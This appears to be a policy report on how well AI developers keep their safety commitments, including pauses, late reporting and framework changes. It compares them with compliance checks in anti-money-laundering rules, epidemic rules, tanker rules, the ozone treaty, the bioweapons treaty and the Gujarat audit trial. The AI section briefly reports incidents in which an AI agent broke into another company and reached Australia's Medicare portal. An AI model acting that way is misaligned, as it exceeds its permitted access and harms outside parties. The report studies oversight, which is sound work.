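| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Internal safety tests | From the press |
| Anthropic's pause, summer | Not under its two promises to delay | Two incidents | From Anthropic, weeks later |
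| Anthropic's slowdown, November | No; Anthropic called it voluntary | No incident | From Anthropic |

OpenAI's entries are unclear because its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. The framework may have influenced the company's decisions, but Altman attributed the first pause to the breach. Anthropic's two promises to delay are about its position relative to rivals, not incidents.

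These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes accept commercial harm. OpenAI said its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Anthropic's November slowdown is stronger evidence, because no incident forced the company to act and it had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Management had new shareholders to answer to, and the company's value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

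The pauses after incidents are weaker evidence that a company would stop at a threshold before anyone was harmed. Once an agent has broken into another company, continuing as before risks further break-ins, lawsuits and angry governments. So a pause may be in a company's interest even if it cares little about its published promises. The old Anthropic pledge was meant for the harder case, when tests suggest a danger but nothing has yet gone wrong.

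The pauses were also short compared with what that pledge might have required. They count against the idea that no company can withstand pausing alone, but a company that can withstand a six-week pause may not withstand a two-year one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies should slow down enough to act safely. He hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, but until then the company can reverse them without breaking a commitment.

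A pause is no worse for safety because it is voluntary, and a company that pauses voluntarily has been more careful than its framework required. But customers and governments cannot plan around a decision that depends on who is running the company at the time, and they would probably never learn when management had considered a pause and decided against it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a related problem in an essay on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They called for shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each capability threshold. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule in February, but the shared standards would apply to every company, so a cautious one would lose less by following them.

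The proposal has no enforcement mechanism, as Webtekno points out. OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for the thresholds, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has shared, because they come from tests on its internal code.

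Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, made another costly promise that autumn when it agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this but argues that the companies have not given the full access they promised, because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive and awkward. This is one critic's assessment, but the obstacle he describes would affect even a company with nothing to hide about safety.

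### Late documents and late reports

A company can also avoid the burden of a safety commitment by carrying it out late. Grok 4, for example, was released without a model card. Publishing such a card later would still satisfy a promise to publish one, but customers would already be using the model.

Anthropic does not have to publish one of its new Risk Reports with each model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest report, it must explain publicly how the model changes the risks. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model poses significant extra risk. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a full report may also omit events from the 30 days before publication. Anthropic wants the time to make its reports more thorough, which is reasonable, but several of the year's incidents involved models in training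 or testing, before public release.

Late reporting is more serious when an incident has already affected someone outside the company. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about the access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A company may need time to establish what its systems did, and a hasty report can be wrong. But a government that hears late has less chance to examine fresh records, close the weakness and warn anyone affected, and it has to rely more on the company's account.

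OpenAI's voluntary commitments would not have helped Australia much. The Seoul promise to share information covers only a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the US government, and it sets no deadline. OpenAI could therefore report late to the Australian government without clearly breaking the promise.

### Learning or backsliding

Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks. Tests become outdated, new dangers appear, and a rule that seemed sensible in 2023 may now waste effort. SaferAI's researchers accept this, but they found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening.

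Anthropic keeps such a log, and two of its entries show how much one can help. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin it had promised. It then extended the limit to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement.

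Anthropic could be criticized for missing its targets and then changing them. The company says that three-month deadlines had led to rushed tests, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin reliably. The three-day delay was trivial, and less frequent but better tests may well be safer. The second explanation is harder to judge, because a margin matters most when measurements are uncertain. Readers can debate these changes only because Anthropic disclosed both the shortfalls and its reasons.

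The timing of another change looks worse, because Anthropic may have lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. It activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. An expert could reply that a single thief could post the weights online for everyone. Outsiders can't tell Anthropic's motive from the log, but they can dispute the specific claim it records.

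The company's Roadmap has a similar record. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can see that Anthropic did not quietly change the target or the deadline, but they depend on the company's own comparison to know whether it succeeded.

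The decision to drop the pause pledge is harder to judge from a log, because Anthropic's main reason for it concerns other companies. Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead. Doing so would support its claim to have made the policy more realistic, while failing to do so would break even this weaker promise. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know how capable the unreleased models at Anthropic and its rivals were. Anthropic itself expects that it often won't know enough about its rivals to be sure.

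## Which checks on governments have narrowed the gap in other fields?

Governments have set up schemes to check one another's conduct on money laundering, epidemics, oil pollution, the ozone layer, biological weapons and the quality of government. Four of these six schemes are based on binding treaties. The other two, the Financial Action Task Force and the African Peer Review Mechanism, are based on voluntary commitments and have had very different results, so legal force alone cannot explain why some checks changed what governments did.

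### How the Financial Action Task Force checks a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 as a G7 project against drug money. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions, most of them through nine regional bodies, have committed to its 40 recommendations. Under the recommendations, governments should, for example, make money laundering a crime, require banks to verify their customers' identities, and ensure that the authorities can find out who really owns a company.

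FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, which have taken place about once a decade. Experts, mostly from other governments, examine the country's laws and then visit to see how the system works in practice. They discuss a draft report with the government and present it to the full membership before FATF publishes it. The report rates the country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations, from non-compliant to compliant. It separately rates effectiveness, from low to high, on 11 outcomes, including whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money launderers. A country can therefore be rated well on its laws and badly on its results.

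A country with a certain number of failing ratings is automatically eligible for public listing, the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book about the lists. The government then has time to show that it is improving. If it does too little, FATF's members decide by consensus whether to list it, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA, 2025). The fixed threshold makes it harder for members to overlook a friendly government's failings, but politics can still affect the decision because it requires consensus.

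Countries on FATF's "grey list" have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The list carries no formal penalty, and FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains that, for countries on the "blacklist", FATF urges all governments to require extra checks on transactions and, in the most serious cases, to apply countermeasures. Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the blacklist in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

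FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list on 25 October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan covering supervision of banks, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved a visit to check that the reforms were working and would last. It removed the country from the list on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The visit is the part of this process closest to verification, because the assessors do not have to rely only on what the government reports from a distance.

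### What the lists changed

The best evidence that publicly listing non-compliant countries works comes from laws against financing terrorism. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that public listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. About 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009, the year before FATF introduced its current lists. About six years later, more than 100 did.

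In her talk, Morse compared countries that FATF listed with those it did not. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had a strong law, but an unlisted country had only about a 25 percent chance of having one. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. Some listed countries acted faster than Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list.

FATF does not choose countries at random, so this comparison cannot prove that the list caused the change. A country with no law has more room to improve than one with a good law, and each listed country also receives a plan that spells out what to fix. But in 2009, none of the listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of the countries that FATF never listed. It is hard to see why the listed countries would have overtaken the others when they did without some pressure from FATF. The figures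 do not show how much of that pressure came from the publicity and how much from the plan.

By FATF's own count, it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions by October 2024 and publicly named 112 of them. Of those 112, 85 (76 percent) had made the required reforms and left the process. *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, cites these figures as proof that listing is effective. They are weaker evidence than Morse's comparison, because FATF itself decides when a reform is good enough and the count does not estimate what the countries would have done without being listed.

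### Do banks punish listed countries?

Morse argues that private banks do the enforcing. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for handling criminal money, so banks look for simple ways to tell which customers are risky, and one of them is to check whether a country is on the list. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive. Banks in that country lose business and press their government to pass the laws that FATF wants. In the Philippines, where many families depend on money from relatives abroad, the companies that transfer it were important advocates of reform.

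If this explanation is right, less money should flow into a country after FATF lists it. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper covering 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine-learning method called lasso to select which other influences on investment to control for, from a range that includes interest rates, growth and global market sentiment. They estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

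In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller effect, between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion in a quarter, that is a loss of $130 million to $260 million, compared with $760 million under the earlier estimate. They also looked at a narrow period around each listing date, when little else is likely to have changed, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the effect went away, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

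Other researchers doubt that there is a consistent effect. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reported results that supported earlier doubts about the role of markets. Part of the disagreement comes from missing data. Morse's estimate that bank lending fell by about 15 percent rests on 656 quarterly observations, because many countries lacked figures for the control variables. Without those controls, the sample grows to 2,680 observations, and the estimated fall shrinks to 2 or 3 percent and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The controls made little difference in the smaller sample, so which countries are included seems to matter more than the controls.

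Banks might not react much, however. They have to consult many official lists, some of which conflict, and they can learn more about individual customers by buying detailed information than from their nationality.

The finding about laws can still hold despite the dispute about money, because a finance minister who expects a listing to drive investors away has a reason to act even if that expectation is wrong. But if the fear is exaggerated, the scheme could weaken once governments notice that listed countries are doing reasonably well.

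### Laws without results

The most common complaint about FATF is that governments pass laws to get off the list and then do little with them. FATF's own ratings support the complaint. In a report on its fourth round of evaluations, FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Results were far worse:

| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
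| Laws and regulations overall | 76% of countries satisfactory |
| Laws on who really owns companies | 52% adequate |
| Results on who really owns companies | 9% substantially effective |
| Supervision of banks and other businesses | 10% effective |
| Prevention by banks and other businesses | 3% better than "moderate" |

FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and do not focus on results. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states meet or largely meet the recommendation to make money laundering a crime, yet leaks have revealed serious failures to enforce the rules. Records leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Nershi also cites experiments in which researchers approached banks to test how well they screened new customers. Wealthy countries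 were among the worst performers, so lack of money cannot be the only reason for weak enforcement.

Some of the gap between laws and results arises because a parliament can pass a law in months, but investigators need years to build complicated cases. Capacity also matters. More than 80 percent of FATF's members, which include most of the largest economies, had a good understanding of their risks, compared with 19 percent of other countries. In October 2026, FATF's president said that assessors had found low effectiveness in 84 percent of the outcomes they rated in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

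FATF has tried to respond to both problems. Its fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results. Côte d'Ivoire had to increase investigations and prosecutions as well as change its rules to leave the list. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members have also agreed to adapt assessments to countries with little capacity. The complaint about empty laws therefore applies more to the early years of the lists than to the present system, though it is too soon to tell whether the new approach will produce better results.

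There is little evidence on whether the whole effort reduces crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of illicit funds. These figures leave out the crimes the rules deter, which nobody can count directly. Morse reports that countries have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after they adopt strong laws on terrorist financing, but she warns against reading this as cause and effect. A government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures against terrorism.

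Listing can also hurt people who have nothing to do with crime. Some banks find it cheaper to leave a poor country than to check its customers properly. For a time, no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru, according to Morse. FATF has told banks to judge customers individually, but it cannot control how they react. Critics also object that a small group of mostly rich states writes the rules and that countries with little financial crime must spend scarce money following them.

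### Scoring readiness for epidemics

The International Health Regulations are binding on the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), which adopted the current version in 2005. They require each country to be able to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks, originally by June 2012. In 2014, 81 states asked for a second two-year extension and another 48 did not report their status or intentions, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015).

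Governments score their own laboratories, disease surveillance, emergency planning and other capacities every year. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO added a voluntary joint external evaluation. The government first scores itself from 1 to 5 in each area. Foreign experts then visit, question officials, look at the evidence and agree on final scores with the government. This is peer review with some verification, but the government still supplies much of the evidence and has a say in the scores.

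Deol, Hannon and colleagues report in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) that experts routinely question whether the self-assessments are reliable, because governments can manipulate them. External evaluations were meant to solve this problem, but governments still make limited use of them.

Governments have tended to score themselves higher than outside experts do, but it is hard to say exactly by how much. Suppose a ministry scores its laboratories at 80 percent and a visiting team gives them 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. The ministry may have exaggerated, but it may also have improved its laboratories after the visit or answered a slightly different question. Governments that invite outsiders are probably more confident or more honest than those that refuse, so the countries with the most inflated scores may be missing from the comparison.

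The external evaluation gives outsiders better information, but there is less reason to think it changes what governments do. A low score has no formal consequence. The country is supposed to write a plan to fix the weaknesses, but the evaluation provides no money to carry it out. High scores have not reliably predicted performance either. An outside team gave the United States high marks in most areas in 2016, four years before the country suffered one of the largest death tolls of the COVID-19 pandemic. The scores measured laboratories and plans, while much of the response depended on political decisions.

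WHO's members did not adopt a stronger check in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. Deol and colleagues report that negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the text and settled for "monitoring implementation". For now, the agreement requires only periodic reports from the states that join, and leaves a later conference to decide how to review them.

### Why tanker owners obeyed one rule and ignored another

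Oil tankers used to wash their tanks with seawater and fill them with more seawater as ballast for the return journey. They pumped the oily mixture into the sea before loading the next cargo. Governments tried to stop this with two kinds of binding rules, and *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared how well each worked.

Discharge rules, which dated from a 1954 treaty that governments tightened in 1969, limited how much oil a tanker could release and where. Equipment rules came from the MARPOL agreements of 1973 and 1978. They required large tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep ballast water away from the oil, or a system for washing the tanks with crude oil, which leaves more of the residue in the cargo. New large crude tankers needed both.

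Tanker crews widely ignored the discharge limits. But by the early 1990s, well over 90% of large tankers had the equipment the other rules required, including older ships whose owners had to refit them. This is surprising because separate ballast tanks are expensive and take up space that could carry cargo, while a captain could reduce discharges by operating the ship more carefully.

Mitchell attributes the difference to how easily violations of each rule could be detected and punished. To prove an illegal discharge, someone had to catch a ship in the act, often at night and far from land, and link the oil to that ship. Even then, the case usually went to the country where the ship was registered, which had little interest in prosecuting. By contrast, an inspector in port could check at any time whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks. Port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked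 them, which cost the owner money immediately and did not depend on a foreign court.

The equipment rules also made violations harder to commit. A captain needed only the crew's help to discharge oil at sea, but an owner who wanted a tanker without the required equipment needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and each of these businesses had reasons to refuse.

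This evidence is unusually strong for a study of treaties, because the same governments and shipping companies, in the same period and with much the same interests, obeyed one set of rules and broke the other. Differences in wealth, culture or political will between countries therefore cannot explain the result. Washing tanks with crude oil saves some cargo, so that requirement partly paid for itself, but owners also installed the separate ballast tanks, which brought no such saving.

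The comparison is limited because a crew with the right equipment could still fail to use it properly and discharge oil illegally. But separate ballast tanks keep most of the ballast water clean whatever the crew intends, so in this case a rule that was easier to check also dealt with a large part of the problem.

### Reports, money and air samples under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is binding, and its parties must report every year how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce, import and export. Developing countries that struggle to report or comply can get technical help and money from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which has spent several billion dollars.

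The protocol also has a procedure for countries that fall behind. Another party, the treaty's secretariat or the country itself can raise a problem. A committee of ten parties then discusses it with the government and recommends a plan with annual targets. The parties can offer money and advice, issue a warning, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including those over trade in the chemicals. Because a government can expect help, it has some reason to admit a failure early.

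Russia used the procedure in 1995, when it told the other parties it would miss the deadline for ending production of the main chemicals. The parties asked for better data and a timetable, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and tied international funding to progress. With the help of that money, Russia closed its production plants by the end of 2000, about five years late. The funding was probably essential, since Russia's economy was in crisis, but the conditions gave donors some assurance that the money would go to closing the plants.

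All of this relies on governments' own figures, which can be false or incomplete. Atmospheric measurements provide a separate check. By 2010 the protocol had banned almost all production of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam. Stations around the world measure how much of it is in the air, and scientists know how quickly it breaks down, so they can calculate how much is emitted each year.

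In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012, even though reported production was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but not enough to explain the rise, so the team concluded that someone was probably making it again.

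The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then interviewed Chinese foam manufacturers, several of whom admitted using the banned chemical because it was cheaper. In 2019, another scientific team combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind models to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China. China inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

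The exposure probably caused much of this fall, since emissions dropped soon afterward and in the region the scientists had identified. But even this check was slow, as the extra emissions had gone on for about five years before scientists published their finding. Their stations also covered East Asia better than many other regions, so they could not locate all of the increase. The air measurements worked because CFC-11 has no significant natural source and spreads through the whole atmosphere, and few other forbidden activities leave evidence that is so easy to collect from another country.

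The protocol's broader success is harder to credit to its checks. Downs and colleagues pointed out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, and manufacturers developed substitutes that made later cuts cheaper. The Russian and CFC-11 cases are better evidence, because in both a particular change followed a particular check.

### Reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its parties from developing or possessing biological weapons. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, which now cover high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Sending these reports is only a political commitment, whereas the ban is legally binding.

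Fewer than half of the scheme's parties sent a report in any given year until the early 2020s, when the share reached about half. Governments face no consequences for failing to report, and some let only the other parties read their reports. A handful of officials in Geneva collect the reports and remind governments of the deadline, but they have no authority to judge whether the reports are true.

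More reports would not necessarily mean better compliance. The Soviet Union sent reports from 1987 onwards, but they did not expose the biological weapons programme it was running, the largest in history. When anthrax had leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials had blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

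Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would put its defence and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection has some force. A small laboratory can make a dangerous germ, and the same equipment can produce vaccines, so a weapons programme is harder for inspectors to find than a ballast tank.

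Without inspectors, a government also has no good way to clear itself of a false charge. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and the UN Security Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation. Most governments did not believe the accusation, but there was no standing body to examine the laboratories and publish its findings.

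### The African Peer Review Mechanism

African leaders created the African Peer Review Mechanism in 2003 to improve how their countries are governed. Membership is voluntary, and more than 40 states have joined. The mechanism covers democracy, economic management, the conduct of companies, and social and economic development.

Under the African Peer Review Mechanism, a country first assesses itself with a long questionnaire and consults its citizens, then drafts a programme of action. A team led by a member of the mechanism's panel of respected Africans visits, meets the government and its critics, and writes its own report. The government can reply to the report but cannot change its findings. The other members' heads of state discuss the report with the country's leader, and the mechanism publishes it. The country should then report regularly on its programme of action.

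Some of these reviews were frank and perceptive, but the governments did not do enough in time about the serious dangers they identified. The 2006 review of Kenya warned about ethnic divisions and land disputes, and violence after the December 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people. The 2007 report on South Africa warned about hostility to foreigners. President Thabo Mbeki's government disputed the finding, and attacks on migrants killed 62 people in May 2008.

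It is hard to find reforms that clearly happened because of a review. Kenya's new constitution, adopted in 2010, dealt with several of the problems identified in the country's review. But Kenyans had been demanding a new constitution since the 1990s, and the violence and the peace agreement that followed it gave politicians a much stronger reason to act than the review did. The review may have helped by putting the problems on record.

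The mechanism has no penalty for ignoring a report and no dedicated fund for a country's programme of action. A government can also delay its review or never start one, and many members have taken years to complete their first. Presidents who will face reviews of their own may be reluctant to criticise a colleague harshly. FATF's members also review one another, but a bad FATF report can lead to a public listing that banks and investors notice. The African reports give people outside government much less to act on, because they are long, cover almost everything a state does, and do not class countries as passing or failing.

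### How the schemes compare

Six cases are too few to prove which features matter, and governments may accept strict checks mainly where they already want to solve the problem. But the cases suggest that good information is not enough by itself. The reviewers of Kenya and South Africa were right about the dangers but changed little, while ports' power to detain tankers changed how owners built their ships. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues similarly found that treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than those with only oversight.

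Ports, insurers and perhaps banks, rather than a treaty body, imposed some of the penalties that worked, or governments believed they would. Help mattered most when a country could not afford to comply, as with Russia.

| Scheme | Binding? | Who checks | On what evidence | Consequence of a bad finding | Help offered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | No | Experts from other governments | Laws, records and visits | Public listing; possible loss of foreign money | Action plan and training | Many more laws; results still weak |
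| International Health Regulations | Yes, but outside evaluation is voluntary | The government itself; visiting experts if invited | Self-scores, documents and visits | None | Advice, with no guaranteed funding | Better information; little proof of better responses |
| Oil tanker equipment rules | Yes | Port inspectors, classification societies and insurers | The ship itself | Detention; no certificate or insurance | Little | Nearly all large tankers installed the equipment |
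| Montreal Protocol | Yes | A committee of parties; independent scientists | Government data and air measurements | Warnings, trade limits and exposure | Money and technical help | Russian plants closed; CFC-11 emissions fell again |
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | The ban is; the reports are not | Nobody | Governments' own reports | None | Help with filling in the forms | About half of parties report; the Soviet programme stayed hidden |
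| African Peer Review Mechanism | No | A panel, a visiting team and other heads of state | Self-assessment, interviews and visits | Discussion among leaders and a published report | Advice, with no dedicated fund | Accurate warnings; few reforms clearly due to a review |

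## Which checks on companies have narrowed the gap in other industries?

Companies usually hire their own auditors, whereas governments under review by the Financial Action Task Force do not hire their reviewers. A company chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year if it dislikes the report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Their trial changed the audit market in the Indian state of Gujarat and measured the effects on audits and pollution. It is the best available evidence on how to check companies. Research on chemical firms, environmental certificates, supplier factories and nuclear plants is weaker, but it covers arrangements that the trial did not test.

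### Responsible Care, a code that nobody checked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Its main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

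The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members promised an "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, which a company could have achieved by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the first decade.

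*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, tested whether the code made a difference. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

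Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore more confident that the code did not speed up its members' improvement, and cautious about claiming that it caused the slower progress.

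The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have truthfully reported that pollution fell sharply under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows how little the code contributed to that drop. Members kept improving at about their old pace after 1990, while other companies sped up.

The comparison would make members look worse if they had reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, or had made the easiest cuts before the study began. The code also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which King and Lenox did not measure.

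Their explanation combines two problems also found in insurance, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection arises because companies with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they join. Moral hazard arises because they can ease off once they have the label, since outsiders cannot tell them apart from members that are trying. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both as general obstacles to self-regulation.

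The association later brought in outside checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative responding to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. This answered part of the criticism, but an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures, not that it pollutes less. The association also changed the code and the checks at about the same time, so even a clear fall in members' emissions afterwards would be hard to attribute to the auditors.

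### ISO 14001 and the problem of who joins

ISO 14001 is a better test of outside certification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched this environmental standard in 1996. A plant that wants a certificate must review its environmental effects, plan improvements, decide who is responsible for them and correct problems. It does not have to meet any particular emissions limit. A plant may declare on its own that it meets the standard, but ISO strongly encourages it to hire an outside auditor. Setting up the system and having it audited can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

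In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American plants subject to the Clean Air Act. They judged each plant's conduct by how much time it spent in breach of government rules, not by whether it was certified. They estimate that certified plants complied better than they would have without certification. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that certified plants also pollute less on average.

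Simply comparing certified plants with others would prove very little, because well-run plants may be more likely to apply. Potoski and Prakash therefore adjusted for each plant's earlier record and the factors that lead plants to join. These adjustments help, but they cannot rule out every hidden difference. For example, a new manager might clean up a plant and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the manager's work would then look like an effect of certification.

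Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system catches those that come from ignorance of the rules, but they say they have no direct evidence for this. It is also possible that certification worked mainly by helping plants avoid the legal penalties they already faced for breaching the Clean Air Act. A chemical company that neglected Responsible Care faced no such penalties.

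The law can also discourage audits. An auditor may uncover violations that a regulator then punishes, so some companies would rather not look.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered many of the plants in the state with the greatest potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

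Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor whose reports were inaccurate. But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did not follow them up, but lost.

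Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The plants did not volunteer, so the trial avoids the self-selection that complicates research on ISO 14001.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
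| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Who checked the auditor | In practice, hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20 percent of readings again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year for auditors whose readings matched the re-checks |

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average remained 45,000, so the researchers added an incentive to be accurate without spending more on fees.

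The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Late in the second year they also visited a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check them. Under both systems, the researchers could compare what auditors reported with a second measurement.

They found that auditors under the old system had often made up their readings. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not suspiciously low, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that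 a plant was within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent, but some auditors still cheated. At plants under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges'.

The same audit firms told the truth more often when the new system gave them a reason to, so better auditors signing up does not explain the result. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one.

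The higher fee alone was probably not enough either. An auditor could have taken the money, invented the readings as before and saved about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs. The re-checks made this risky, because an auditor could expect to lose well-paid work if the regulator found false readings.

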